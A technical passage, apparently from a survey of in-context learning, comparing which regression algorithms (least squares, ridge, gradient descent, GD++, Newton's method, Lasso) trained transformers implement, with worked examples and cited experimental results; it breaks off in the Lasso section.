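On linear regression, a single attention layer can do more than average the labels if it has more than one head. He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, trained one-layer softmax transformers with d = 5, 40 examples and a noise variance of 0.1. With one head, the model became a kernel smoother multiplied by a constant. It scaled the inner products by about 0.52 and the resulting average by about 1.42, so its weights were all positive but summed to more than 1. It could predict somewhat outside the range of the labels, but never a negative number from positive labels.

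With two heads, training consistently produced a pair with opposite signs. One head favoured examples similar to the query, the other favoured examples pointing away from it, and the model subtracted the second average from the first. The scale γ applied to the inner products was small, about 0.13. For small γ the softmax weight of an example is approximately

(1/k)(1 + γ(xᵢ − x̄)·x_query),

where x̄ is the average input. The second head has −γ in place of γ, so subtraction cancels the constant part and leaves weights proportional to (xᵢ − x̄)·x_query. These are the weights of one gradient step from zero, with the average input subtracted from each example.

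The learned values fit this reading well. The multiplier on each head's output had a magnitude of about 3.5, which gives an effective learning rate of 2 × 3.5 × 0.13 ≈ 0.91, compared with the theoretical prediction of 0.88. The two-head model also had a lower error than the one-head model, so in this case training moved away from the plain kernel smoother once the architecture allowed it.

Models with more than two heads learned nearly the same predictor as those with two, and all of them remained less accurate than optimally tuned ridge regression. They lacked the correction for overlap between particular examples, which adding heads to a single layer did not provide.

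## Comparing predictions and adding noise

Ruling out label averages still leaves several regression methods, and error curves are a poor way to choose between them because two methods can have the same error but make different predictions. With 21 noiseless examples in 20 dimensions, the averaging estimator has an expected normalised error of 1, the same as the zero predictor. The average squared gap between their predictions is 2 in the same units, because the squared length of the averaging estimator's weight vector is on average twice that of w.

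More generally, if two methods both have error e, the average squared gap between their predictions can range from 0, when the predictions are always the same, to 4e, when their errors are equal and opposite. The gap can therefore be at most 0.0024 if both errors are 0.0006, but as large as 2 if both are 0.5.

### Two measures of agreement

*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* measures agreement directly. Its squared prediction difference (SPD) is

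SPD(A₁, A₂) = E[ (A₁(D)(x′) − A₂(D)(x′))² ],

where D is a random set of examples, x′ is a random query, and A(D)(x′) is the prediction of method A for that query given those examples. The true label does not appear in the formula.

The other measure, implicit linear weight difference (ILWD), compares weight vectors. A transformer does not report one, so the experimenter keeps D fixed, collects the model's predictions for many queries x′ᵢ, and fits a weight vector to them:

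ŵ_A = the w that minimises Σ ( A(D)(x′ᵢ) − w·x′ᵢ )²

ILWD(A₁, A₂) = E[ |ŵ_A₁ − ŵ_A₂|² ].

Methods such as ridge regression already have a weight vector, so they don't need a fit. In the worked prompt, ridge regression with λ = 1 and two gradient steps both predict 0 for the query (0, 1), but the squared distance between their weight vectors, (1, 0) and (1.25, 0), is 0.0625. The squared distance between the least squares weight vector, (2, −1), and that of ridge regression is 2.

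When both methods are linear in the query and the queries are standard normal, SPD and ILWD are equal. If a model is not quite linear, its SPD from a linear method is the ILWD plus the average squared size of the part of its output that no weight vector can reproduce. Using both measures therefore shows whether a disagreement comes from different weights or from the model not being linear.

SPD also has a simple relation to error when one of the methods is the Bayes-optimal predictor B. For any other method A,

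error(A) = error(B) + SPD(A, B).

This holds because B predicts the mean label given the prompt, so the difference between A's and B's predictions is uncorrelated with B's remaining error. A method with exactly the optimal error must therefore make the optimal predictions. Likewise, the vertical gap between the transformer and least squares on a noiseless error plot equals their SPD. But subtracting two errors gives a very imprecise estimate of the SPD. If the optimal error is 0.5 and the SPD is 0.00001, getting the standard error of the subtraction down to 0.00001 takes about 200,000 prompts, even when both methods get the same prompts. Averaging the squared differences between predictions gives a fair estimate from a few hundred prompts.

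Fu and colleagues instead use two cosine similarities, one between the lists of errors that two methods make along a prompt and one between their fitted weight vectors. The cosine between errors is less sensitive to differences between methods on short prompts, where both methods share a large unavoidable error. If the true label is 3 and two methods predict 0.2 and −0.2, their errors are −2.8 and −3.2, which are similar even though the predictions have opposite signs.

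### Prompts with fewer examples than dimensions

Methods that fit noiseless examples exactly make the same predictions once the examples determine w, so they can differ only on ambiguous prompts, which have fewer examples than dimensions. For example, if gradient descent starts from a random standard normal vector and runs to convergence, the normalised SPD between it and least squares in 8 dimensions is 0.5 with 4 examples and 0 with 8 examples.

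*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* compared a transformer with the baselines at d = 8. The transformer had 16 layers, a width (the length of the internal vectors) of 512 and 4 attention heads, all chosen by a search. It trained for 500,000 steps on noiseless prompts of 40 pairs, with standard normal inputs and weights.

The transformer's normalised SPD and ILWD from least squares were both below 0.01 for almost any number of examples. All the other methods matched the transformer less closely, and the two nearest-neighbour rules were considerably further from it. The single gradient steps were also far from it, since at 8 examples their SPD from least squares equals their own error, which is large.

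With fewer than 8 examples, the transformer's predictions consistently matched, or came very close to, those of the shortest weight vector that fits the examples. The prompt gives no reason to prefer that vector over others that fit, but it is the optimal choice because the training weights were drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero.

Despite this match, the transformer's outputs are noticeably non-linear in the query when it has few examples. A weight vector fitted to the outputs explains more of their variance as the number of examples approaches d, according to an appendix to the same study. Part of this increase may only reflect the growing variance of the predictions. With one example in 8 dimensions, the least-squares prediction has a normalised variance of 0.125, so a non-linear component with variance 0.005 would be 4% of it. With 8 examples, the same component would be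 0.5%.

### Matching the ridge penalty

If the transformer uses the shortest vector because that is optimal for its training tasks, then a model trained on noisy labels should instead match ridge regression with a penalty of σ²/τ², the ratio of the noise variance to the variance of the true weights.

The study tested this prediction at d = 8 with five combinations of noise and prior variance. The table gives the model's SPD from each method, divided by d and averaged over prompts with fewer examples than dimensions, in units of 0.00001. Each column is one training distribution. Prior variance differs between some columns and changes the overall scale, so the meaningful comparisons are within a column.

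| Compared with | σ²/τ² = 0 | 1/16 | 1/9 | 1/4 | 4/9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1.25 | 13.4 | 39.6 | 151 | 413 |
| Ridge, λ = 1/16 | 11.0 | 3.29 | 11.2 | 82.4 | 292 |
| Ridge, λ = 1/9 | 34.9 | 9.65 | 3.86 | 45.0 | 215 |
| Ridge, λ = 1/4 | 169 | 86.4 | 43.9 | 3.30 | 68.1 |
| Ridge, λ = 4/9 | 483 | 309 | 221 | 75.2 | 6.10 |

The Bayes-optimal method has the smallest value in every column. At a ratio of 4/9, the SPD between the model and the optimal ridge predictor is 0.000061, while the SPD between the model and least squares is 0.0041, about 68 times as large. The differences are smaller between neighbouring penalties. At a ratio of 1/16, for example, the next-best penalty is only about three times as far from the model as the optimal one.

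The grid has only five penalties, so the best fit could lie between two of them. A parabola through the lowest value in a column and the values at the next penalty on either side gives a rough estimate of its location. For the middle three columns, the parabola's lowest point is at 0.062, 0.119 and 0.255, compared with optimal penalties of 0.0625, 0.111 and 0.25. The match is therefore closer than the grid alone could show.

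The three columns with ratios of 1/9, 1/4 and 4/9 had the same noise (σ = 0.5) and differed only in the prior (τ = 1.5, 1 and 0.75), but the best-fitting penalty still changed with the ratio. A general tendency to be cautious with noisy labels would not produce this pattern, since the model has to adjust for the noise relative to the typical size of the weights. When a prompt has fewer examples than dimensions, some weight vector fits any labels perfectly, which leaves no errors from which to estimate the noise. The model can therefore hardly work out the ratio from a short prompt, and must have learned it mainly in training.

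These differences have little effect on the error. At 4/9, using least squares instead of the optimal penalty would raise the normalised error by only about 0.004 on these prompts, which would be hard to see on an ordinary error plot.

### How depth and width change the match

Smaller models did not always reach the optimal method. In noiseless experiments at d = 8 and d = 16, the same study varied the depth and re-optimised the other settings each time, then looked for the closest of nine reference methods:

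| Layers | Closest method |
|---|---|
| 1 | One gradient step, but a poor fit |
| 2 to 4 | Ridge regression |
| 8 or more | Least squares |

The labels had no noise, so ridge regression was not optimal here, and the shallower models must have been shrinking their estimates for another reason. A plausible one is that they had too few layers to correct fully for directions that the examples cover weakly. Ridge regression also undercorrects in those directions, but so does gradient descent after a few steps. The nine methods included ridge regression with penalties of 0.1 and 0.5, but no gradient descent with more than one step over the whole prompt. The middle row of the table therefore shows that these models shrink their estimates roughly as ridge regression does, but not how they compute them.

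Width had a similar effect. Models needed a width of at least 16 at d = 8, and 32 at d = 16, to come close to ridge-like solutions. These widths are much smaller than the study's own construction for ridge regression requires, since its vectors grow with d². The study also tested, for dimensions from 1 to 20, how large a model must be to come closer to least squares than to ridge regression with λ = 0.1. A single attention head was enough at every dimension, while the necessary depth and width rose in steps. Fu and colleagues found a compatible result at d = 20, where 12-layer models with one head could imitate least squares at widths of 32 and 64 but not at smaller widths.

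### Noisy prompts for a model trained without noise

In a complementary experiment, Garg and colleagues took their 20-dimensional transformer, which had trained only on exact labels, and added noise of variance 1 to the example labels at test time. Ridge regression with λ = 1 is optimal for these prompts, but the model could not have learned that penalty in training.

The model's error closely matched that of least squares except when the number of examples was close to 20. Around that number, it rose to a peak and then fell again, as the error of least squares does. Statisticians call this pattern double descent.

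The peak arises because least squares must fit the noise as well as the signal. Nakkiran explains that with far fewer than d examples, many weight vectors fit and some are short, but with exactly d examples only one fits, and it usually has to be very long to reproduce the noise. When the number of examples is close to d, each new input lies mostly in the span of the earlier ones, and the estimate divides the noise by the small component outside that span.

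A two-dimensional example shows this. Suppose the inputs are (1, 0) and (1, 0.1) and the true weights are (2, −1), so the exact labels are 2 and 1.9. If noise raises the second label by 0.1, least squares returns (2, 0), an error of 1 in the second weight. With ridge regression at λ = 0.01, the same noise changes that weight by only 0.33, but the penalty biases the estimate even without noise.

Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, derive the exact expected error for Gaussian inputs. When k is greater than d + 1, the squared error against the noiseless label is

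σ² · d / (k − d − 1).

The error in the weights is X⁺ε, where ε is the list of noise values. The error's expected squared length is σ² times the sum of the d diagonal entries of (XᵀX)⁻¹. Each entry is the reciprocal of a sum of k − d + 1 squared standard normal numbers, and the mean of that reciprocal is 1/(k − d − 1). When k is d or d + 1, the sum has only one or two terms and is close to zero often enough that the mean of its reciprocal is infinite.

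With fewer than d − 1 examples, the expected squared error has two parts:

|w|²(1 − k/d) + σ² · k / (d − k − 1).

The first part is the loss from directions the examples don't cover, and the second comes from the noise. As the number of examples increases, the first part shrinks and the second grows. The expectation is again infinite at k = d − 1.

The following errors are normalised by dividing by d, with d = 20 and a noise variance of 1. The ridge column uses the optimal penalty, λ = 1.

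| Examples | Least squares | Ridge, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| 15 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| 18 | 1.0 | 0.26 |
| 20 | infinite | 0.21 |
| 22 | 1.0 | 0.17 |
| 30 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| 40 | 0.053 | 0.048 |

Going from 15 to 18 examples more than doubles the error of least squares. At both 18 and 22 examples, least squares does no better than always predicting zero. The error of optimally tuned ridge regression falls steadily as the number of examples grows.

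The two methods have almost the same error at 10 examples and at 40, so a model that tracks least squares at those lengths could just as well be tracking ridge regression. Most of the evidence for distinguishing them comes from the peak. The height of the peak is unreliable because the true expectation there is infinite, and an average over a finite number of prompts gives an arbitrary finite value that depends mostly on a few extreme prompts. The existence of a peak in the transformer's curve is better evidence, since the optimal ridge predictor does not have one.

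Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2024) did not find the same peak in *Exploring the Robustness of In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*, where they trained transformers of the same size, also for d = 20, and tested them with several kinds of noise. Near 20 examples, the error of least squares rose sharply while the transformer's kept falling. They trained on a dataset built from 10,000 prompts with 100 examples each, whereas Garg and colleagues drew new prompts at every step, so the Cheng and Yu model may have learned a less exact version of least squares. A model that corrects only partly for directions in which the examples vary little would amplify noise less, much as ridge regression does. Neither group measured the SPD between its model and ridge regression, which would show whether the second model was closer to ridge regression.

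### Where the penalty comes from

A model trained without noise behaves at least roughly like least squares on noisy prompts, while models trained with noise match ridge regression with the penalty for their own training distribution. These results indicate that training determines the penalty. Zhao makes the more general point that the algorithm a model uses for in-context learning depends on its training distribution.

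Cheng and colleagues tested this more directly by varying the training and test noise separately, with standard deviations from 0.2 to 1. When the test noise was above 0.5, models trained on noisy labels did clearly better than models trained with little or no noise. When the test noise was small, training with a lot of noise barely affected the two larger models but made the smallest less accurate.

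This asymmetry is what one would expect if the models had learned different ridge penalties, because a penalty that is too large can raise error much less than one that is too small. In 20 dimensions, using λ = 1 on noiseless prompts raises normalised error by about 0.004 with 40 examples and about 0.12 with 20. Using no penalty when the noise variance is 1 raises it by a similar amount with 40 examples, but makes the expected error infinite with 20.

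The penalty is only one part of what a model could take from its training distribution. Turnbull and Simon give the optimal estimate for weights drawn from any normal distribution, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²Σ⁻¹)⁻¹ (Xᵀy + σ²Σ⁻¹μ).

Each direction now has its own penalty, which is larger where the true weights vary less, and the estimate shrinks towards μ instead of zero. Suppose a prompt contains only the noiseless example (1, 0) with label 2, and the training weights vary equally in both directions around a mean of (0, 3). The optimal estimate is (2, 3), so the right prediction for the query (0, 1) is 3, whereas minimum-norm least squares predicts 0. All five settings in the ridge experiment had a mean of zero and equal variances, so they could not test whether a transformer learns a nonzero mean or unequal variances.

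They also kept the noise fixed within each training distribution. If the noise level varies from prompt to prompt, no single penalty is optimal. The best predictor then averages the ridge solutions for the possible noise levels, weighting each by its probability given the examples. *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) proves that one transformer can come close to this optimum. Testing whether a trained model does so requires several ridge baselines, such as those in *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (2024). One uses the same noise estimate for every prompt, another estimates the noise from the prompt, and a third is given the true value. A model that beats the best fixed penalty on such a mixture must be adjusting its predictions to the noise in the prompt.

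## Telling gradient descent from other solvers

A close match with ridge regression shows which function a transformer computes, but not which procedure it uses. The claim that transformers learn in context by gradient descent combines three claims: that some weights make a transformer carry out gradient descent, that training finds such weights, and that the model under study works this way. A proof can establish that such weights exist, but it doesn't show what training finds, which may be quite different and may vary from run to run.

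### One gradient step in one attention layer

von Oswald and colleagues wrote down explicit weights for a single linear self-attention layer, which is an attention layer without the softmax. Each position holds an input together with its label, (xⱼ, yⱼ), and the query's position holds (x_query, 0). The weights make the layer do the following:

1. The request and the address both copy the input and drop the label, so the score between positions i and j is the inner product xᵢ·xⱼ.
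2. The content of position i is its label with the sign reversed, −yᵢ.
3. The layer multiplies each content by its score, adds up the results, multiplies the sum by η/k and adds it to the label slot of position j.

The label slot of position j therefore changes from yⱼ to

yⱼ − (η/k) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ·xⱼ).

One gradient step from zero gives the weight vector ŵ = (η/k)Xᵀy, so the amount subtracted from each label is ŵ·xⱼ. Each example's slot now holds the residual, yⱼ − ŵ·xⱼ. The query's slot holds −ŵ·x_query, and multiplying it by −1 gives the prediction.

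In the worked prompt, the query's scores with the two examples are 0 and 1, and the contents are −2 and −1. With η = 1, the query's slot becomes ½(0·(−2) + 1·(−1)) = −0.5, so the prediction is 0.5, the same as after one gradient step. The examples' labels change from 2 and 1 to 0.5 and −1. A second copy of the layer treats these residuals as labels and adds ½(0·(−0.5) + 1·1) = 0.5 to the query's slot, so the prediction becomes 0, the same as after two gradient steps. The sums must leave out the query's own position, because its slot is no longer zero.

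A stack of K such layers carries out K steps of gradient descent without storing ŵ. Each layer updates the labels instead of the weights, which gives the same predictions as ordinary gradient descent.

### Constructions for ordinary transformers

*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* uses standard layers, including the softmax and the feed-forward network. It proves that one layer can perform any of four operations: copying numbers from one position to a later one, multiplying two matrices stored at the same position, dividing by a stored number, and applying a linear map. A gradient step on one example takes nine of these operations in sequence, which compute w·x, subtract y, multiply the difference by x, subtract a multiple of the result from w, and apply the new weights to the query. Von Oswald and colleagues need only one layer, but they require linear attention and inputs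 already paired with their labels, which this construction does not.

The same study gives a construction for ridge regression that never inverts a matrix from scratch. Each example adds the matrix xxᵀ to XᵀX + λI, and the Sherman–Morrison formula states how the inverse changes. For a symmetric matrix A,

(A + xxᵀ)⁻¹ = A⁻¹ − (A⁻¹x)(A⁻¹x)ᵀ / (1 + xᵀA⁻¹x).

Each update divides only by a single number. In the worked prompt, with λ = 1, the inverse starts as the identity matrix. The first example, (1, 0), changes it to the matrix with rows (0.5, 0) and (0, 1). The second, (1, 1), changes it to the matrix with rows (0.4, −0.2) and (−0.2, 0.6). Multiplying this matrix by Xᵀy = (3, 1) gives (1, 0), the ridge solution found earlier. The theorem covers one update, and stacking more layers extends it to several.

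Transformers can therefore represent at least two quite different solvers. The study describes its constructions as upper bounds on the size a transformer needs to implement an algorithm, "though not necessarily learn" it.

### Whether training finds the gradient step

von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear self-attention layer on noiseless prompts with d = 10 and k = 10, and compared it with one gradient step at the best learning rate. The two had the same loss. Their predictions differed very little, and their sensitivities, the gradients of the prediction with respect to the query, were almost identical in direction and length. The layer and the gradient step therefore produced nearly the same weights from each prompt.

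Von Oswald and colleagues then examined the trained layer's weights. The layer's behaviour depends only on two matrix products, one that sets the scores and one that sets what the layer adds. A factor can move from one product to the other without changing the output, so they first rescaled the trained products to remove this ambiguity. By eye, the rescaled products looked the same as those in the construction. They also averaged the trained and constructed products, and the averaged layer had the same loss as both. Averaging the weights of two networks that work differently usually gives a network that works badly, so the equal loss is stronger evidence than matching predictions.

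Von Oswald and colleagues also applied the trained layer up to 50 times in a row, although training had used it only once. At full strength, both the layer and the gradient step quickly diverged. Multiplying each update by 0.75 made both reduce the loss steadily and by the same amount, as expected if both follow the same update rule.

The result depends on the training data and the architecture. Layers trained on a fixed set of only 128 tasks did not align with gradient descent, while those trained on more than about 2,000 aligned almost perfectly. A single softmax head could not match the gradient step, but adding a second head closed much of the gap, in the way described earlier for the models of He and colleagues.

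A two-layer model matched one gradient step rather than two when inputs and labels alternated in the prompt, as they do in the prompts of Garg and colleagues. Before the model's loss dropped, its first layer's output came to depend strongly on the neighbouring position. Von Oswald and colleagues take this as a sign that the first layer copies each label next to its input, leaving only the second layer to do the regression.

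### Why one layer has little choice

Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2024) proved that one gradient step is the best in-context learner that a single layer of linear self-attention can implement. According to *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024), Ahn and colleagues (2023) proved a similar result for a preconditioned step, in which a fixed matrix multiplies the gradient.

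A symmetry argument shows why. The layer's prediction is a sum of terms that contain each label either not at all, once or squared. If the distribution of tasks is symmetric, w and −w are equally likely. Reversing w reverses the correct answer and every term with a single label, but leaves the other terms unchanged. Those other terms are therefore uncorrelated with the correct answer and can only add error, so the best layer has none. What remains is

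ŷ = x_queryᵀ Γ Xᵀy,

where Γ is a matrix that training sets once for all prompts. This is a preconditioned gradient step from zero. When the inputs and weights have no preferred direction, the best Γ is a multiple of the identity matrix, which leaves an ordinary gradient step with a tuned learning rate.

Given the proof, the one-layer experiments show only that training reaches the optimum, which the proof alone could not guarantee. They are not evidence that transformers favour gradient descent over other solvers, because a single linear layer has no better solver available. Asking whether such a layer "really" runs gradient descent also means little, because one step from zero is the averaging estimator times a constant, and there are no intermediate results that could distinguish the two descriptions.

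The theory is less complete for deeper models, which have more freedom. Giannou and colleagues report that Ahn and colleagues' corresponding result for two layers holds only within a class of sparse weights, and in 2024 they described the best solution for several layers as an open problem.

### GD++ and deeper models

When von Oswald and colleagues trained models with several linear attention layers, the models generally beat the same number of plain gradient steps. A variant called GD++ described them better. In addition to the gradient step, each layer transforms every input, including the query, by

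xⱼ ← (I − γXᵀX) xⱼ,

where γ is a small positive number. (Their formula has XXᵀ because they store inputs as columns.) The same attention layer can do this with the scores it already computes. It only has to add the inputs themselves, multiplied by −γ and their scores, to the input slots.

The transformation helps because gradient descent is slow when the examples cover some directions much more strongly than others. The eigenvalues λ of XᵀX measure this coverage. A learning rate small enough for the largest eigenvalue makes very slow progress along the smallest. GD++ changes each eigenvalue to

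λ(1 − γλ)²,

which reduces large eigenvalues proportionally more than small ones, provided that γλ stays below 1. The labels are still a linear function of the new inputs, so the regression problem keeps its form.

In the worked prompt, the eigenvalues are about 2.62 and 0.38, a ratio of 6.9. With γ = 0.2 they become 0.59 and 0.33, a ratio of 1.8, so the second layer can safely use a learning rate of 4 instead of 1. The two layers then give ŵ = (1.66, −0.58), which is much closer to the true (2, −1) than the (1.25, 0) that two plain steps produce. On the untransformed inputs, a rate of 4 in the second step would give (0.5, −1.5), which is further from the true weights than either of those results.

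The evidence for GD++ is strongest when the model applies one layer repeatedly with the same weights. A layer trained to run twice beat two steps of plain gradient descent and matched GD++ in loss and predictions. Averaging its weights with those of the GD++ construction did not reduce accuracy. γ in these trained layers fell from 0.179 with 10 examples to 0.029 with 100, which makes sense because the entries of XᵀX grow with the number of examples.

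For a five-layer model with different weights in each layer, von Oswald and colleagues had to tune a separate learning rate and γ for every layer. GD++ then matched the model's predictions almost perfectly. But except for some random seeds, they could no longer use the simple rescaling to average the weights without increasing the loss. The weights might still implement GD++ in a form that this rescaling doesn't account for, but the evidence for five layers is mainly that the predictions match those of a baseline with ten tuned settings.

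### Newton's method

Fu and colleagues argue that ordinary deep transformers use curvature far more effectively than gradient descent does. Their comparison is an iterative form of Newton's method, which improves an estimate M of the inverse of S = XᵀX:

M ← 2M − MSM, with ŵ = MXᵀy.

The rule converges quickly. If the first guess for the inverse of 4 is 0.1, the next four are 0.16, 0.218, 0.246 and 0.2499. The relative error starts at 0.6 and is squared at each step, falling to 0.36, 0.13, 0.017 and 0.0003. Gradient descent multiplies the error by the same factor at every step, so with a factor of 0.6 the errors would be 0.36, 0.22, 0.13 and 0.08.

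In general, gradient descent needs a number of steps proportional to κ log(1/ε) to reach error ε, where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue. Newton's method needs on the order of log κ + log log(1/ε) steps.

The two methods are nevertheless closely related. If M starts as a multiple α of the identity matrix, j Newton iterations give exactly the same weight vector as 2ʲ gradient steps from zero at the corresponding learning rate. Both leave a fraction (1 − αλ) raised to the power 2ʲ of the error in a direction with eigenvalue λ. For the worked prompt, with α = ½, the predictions are:

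| Newton iterations | Equivalent gradient steps | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | −0.31 |
| 3 | 8 | −0.70 |
| 4 | 16 | −0.95 |
| 5 | 32 | −0.998 |

The predictions are the same for every row of the table, so no test of predictions at one stage of the computation could tell these methods apart. They differ only in how fast their predictions improve from one stage to the next.

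### How the error falls from layer to layer

Fu and colleagues measured this speed in a 12-layer transformer trained like that of Garg and colleagues, with d = 20 and up to 40 examples. They froze the network and trained a new linear read-out on each layer's vectors to get a prediction from every layer. For each layer, they then found the number of Newton iterations, and separately the number of gradient steps, whose errors had the highest cosine similarity with the layer's errors.

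The predictions improved with depth. Between layers 3 and 9, each layer corresponded to about three more Newton iterations. The number of gradient descent steps needed to match each layer grew exponentially with depth, and some layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps. When there were more examples than dimensions, the error from layer 3 to layer 8 fell faster than it would have if every layer had reduced it by the same factor.

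The speed of convergence is more informative here than the similarity scores. The transformer's errors had an average cosine similarity of 0.991 with those of Newton's method and 0.957 with those of gradient descent, so both methods look close to the transformer. The scores do detect larger differences. Fu and colleagues also trained an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a memory of fixed size. Its errors were most similar to those of gradient descent that makes a single pass through the examples, with a score of 0.954. The transformer's score with that method was 0.806. The LSTM's predictions did not improve from layer to layer.

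Fu and colleagues separated the two solvers more clearly with a harder problem, in which the inputs had a variance of 100 in half of the directions and 1 in the others. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps to converge, but the transformer still matched Newton's method after 21 iterations, the same number as for ordinary inputs. The high-variance directions were different in every prompt, so the model could not have relied on a correction fixed in training, such as the matrix Γ above.

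These results rule out the simplest account, in which each layer performs one plain gradient step, but they don't single out Newton's method. BFGS, which estimates curvature from successive gradients, also advanced in proportion to the number of layers, so Fu and colleagues claim only that the transformer approximates some second-order method, meaning one that uses curvature. Giannou and colleagues describe a family of iterations that raise the error to the nth power at each step. Newton's method is the case n = 2, so three Newton iterations per layer are equivalent to one iteration with n = 8.

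The solver could also be GD++, despite its name. After j plain gradient steps, the solution contains powers of XᵀX only up to about j. With Newton's method, the highest power roughly doubles at every iteration. Under GD++, each transformation turns an eigenvalue λ into a cubic polynomial in λ, so the highest power triples from layer to layer. Fu and colleagues note that Vladymyrov and colleagues later found that a variant of gradient descent can imitate Newton's method in this way. The disagreement over whether transformers use gradient descent is therefore partly about which methods count as gradient descent.

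The available constructions do not explain the measured speed either. Fu and colleagues prove that a transformer can perform j Newton iterations in j + 8 layers, using three of the extra layers to prepare the starting estimate and five to read out the prediction. A 12-layer model built this way would perform four iterations, but the trained model matches about 21. The construction also uses a different attention function and, unlike the trained model, lets positions receive information from later ones. Giannou and colleagues' construction needs two linear attention layers per iteration. For logistic regression, a related method for yes-or-no labels, they found that trained transformers with few layers did better than Newton's method with as many steps as the transformer had layers. Both proofs show that the architecture can implement second-order methods, but the trained models must be doing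 something more efficient.

It is also uncertain whether the network itself forms a prediction at layer 5 and passes it on to layer 6, because a linear read-out trained for layer 5 only shows how good a prediction one could extract there. The depth transitions described in the previous section do not settle this either, because they concern separately trained models of different sizes.

### Reading quantities from the hidden vectors

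A probe is a small model trained to predict some quantity from a network's internal vectors while the network stays fixed. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* used probes to look for Xᵀy and the least-squares weight vector in a 16-layer transformer trained on problems with d = 4. The first part of each probe selected positions to read, and the second part, either a linear map or a small neural network, converted their vectors into a prediction.

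Xᵀy became readable around layer 7 and the weight vector around layer 12. The small neural network recovered both more accurately than the linear map, so the transformer stores them in a non-linear form. The probes mostly read each quantity at the position of the latest label. Once the prompt had four examples, enough to determine the weights exactly, the probes read it about equally at all label positions from the fourth onwards.

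The study also trained a transformer on prompts that all had the same weight vector, so the model had nothing to learn from the examples. Probes recovered Xᵀy much less accurately from that model. Without this control, a neural-network probe's success might reflect calculation the probe did itself from the raw examples.

The order in which Xᵀy and the weight vector appear fits the idea that the transformer first collects Xᵀy and then corrects it for the overlap between inputs. But gradient descent, Newton's method and the ridge formula all start from Xᵀy and end with a weight vector, so finding both does not distinguish these methods. The non-linear storage is evidence against the study's own constructions, which hold the quantities as plain numbers in fixed slots.

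A probe would be more informative if it looked for a quantity that only one method produces. In the construction of von Oswald and colleagues, the label slots would hold residuals, whereas in the Sherman–Morrison construction the model would store a full d × d inverse matrix that changes with every example. Even if a probe can read such a quantity, the model may not use it to make its prediction. To show that it does, an experimenter would have to change the stored value and check that the output changes as the algorithm implies.

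### Different mechanisms from the same training

Recent work gives further reasons to examine models individually. Dragutinović and colleagues, who analysed softmax attention as a step of kernel gradient descent, also tested whether training produces that step. Their task was classification with five classes, 100 examples and five-dimensional inputs of length 1. They used a grid search to choose the kernel width and a constant for the step size. The resulting kernel step closely matched the trained layer in loss and in the probability assigned to the correct class on individual prompts.

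Most of the trained layers gave high weight to examples near the query and favoured the labels of those examples. Others gave high weight to the most distant examples and ruled out their labels. The same architecture and kind of training thus produced two strategies. The kernel-descent account in the main results describes the first.

The same question arises in straight-line regression for networks that may be too small to implement gradient descent. In *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, Hagiwara (2026) studied networks with two linear attention layers, two heads per layer and internal vectors of length 4. Like the networks in the follow-up study discussed earlier, they were trained on least-squares predictions. The best network was about as accurate as four well-tuned gradient steps, although Hagiwara's construction of only two gradient steps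 takes three layers.

Hagiwara suggests that the network instead computes the exact formula, which contains the slope C/V, a covariance divided by a variance. Attention can compute C and V by multiplying and adding, but it cannot divide. Layer normalisation can do the division, because this standard step divides the vector at each position by its own standard deviation when rescaling it to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

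In the construction, the first layer subtracts the averages from the inputs and labels. The second layer produces the vector (V, c, −c, −V) at each position, where c is a very small multiple of C(x − x̄). The standard deviation of this vector is almost exactly V/√2, so normalising the vector turns c into a multiple of (C/V)(x − x̄), the slope term of the least-squares line.

If a trained network divides by V in this way, the reciprocal of the standard deviation in its second layer should correlate with 1/V across prompts. Hagiwara trained ten networks and found a correlation above 0.9 in two of them, including the most accurate. In the other eight, it ranged from 0.22 to 0.82, but four of those eight were more accurate than the less accurate of the two networks above 0.9. In the earlier study, the most accurate of ten networks had a correlation of only 0.51, and Hagiwara concludes that another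 solver must exist.

The argument against gradient descent in these networks is suggestive but incomplete, because it depends on how many layers one particular construction needs, and a layer that implements GD++ can make more progress than one plain gradient descent step. Hagiwara also expects that larger networks might use gradient descent. Still, the runs differed only in their random starting weights and training samples, and most reached similarly low errors with clearly different values of the one internal quantity Hagiwara checked. Finding a solver in one trained network is therefore weak evidence that another network trained the same way uses it.

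## Sparse linear regression compared with the Lasso

The solvers compared so far treat all input coordinates alike, which suits tasks whose weights all come from the same normal distribution. Garg and colleagues also trained a transformer on sparse tasks. For each task, they drew a 20-dimensional weight vector from the standard normal distribution and set 17 randomly chosen entries to zero. The labels had no noise, and the training protocol was the same as for ordinary linear functions. The positions of the three nonzero weights, called the support, change from task to task, so the model has to infer them from the examples.

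### Why least squares wastes examples

If the three nonzero weights' positions were known, three noiseless examples would be enough to find their values. Least squares needs 20 examples because it solves for all 20 weights. With fewer, it returns the shortest weight vector that fits the data, which usually has nonzero values in every coordinate. For example, if the only input is (1, 2) and its label is 2, the shortest vector that fits is (0.4, 0.8). But if only one weight is nonzero, the true vector must be (2, 0) or (0, 1).

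The expected error of least squares, divided by the average squared length of w, which is 3, is 1 − k/d, the same as on ordinary tasks. No method that is linear in the labels can do better. Because the entries of w are uncorrelated, the expected squared error of a prediction Σ aᵢyᵢ is still proportional to the squared distance from the query to Σ aᵢxᵢ, and least squares already minimises that distance.

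On sparse tasks, linear smoothers such as nearest-neighbour rules and ridge regression therefore cannot have an expected error below 0.75 with 5 examples or 0.5 with 10. A model with a lower expected error must make predictions that are non-linear in the labels.

### How the Lasso produces zeros

The Lasso chooses the weight vector that minimises

(1/2k) Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)² + α Σ |wⱼ|,

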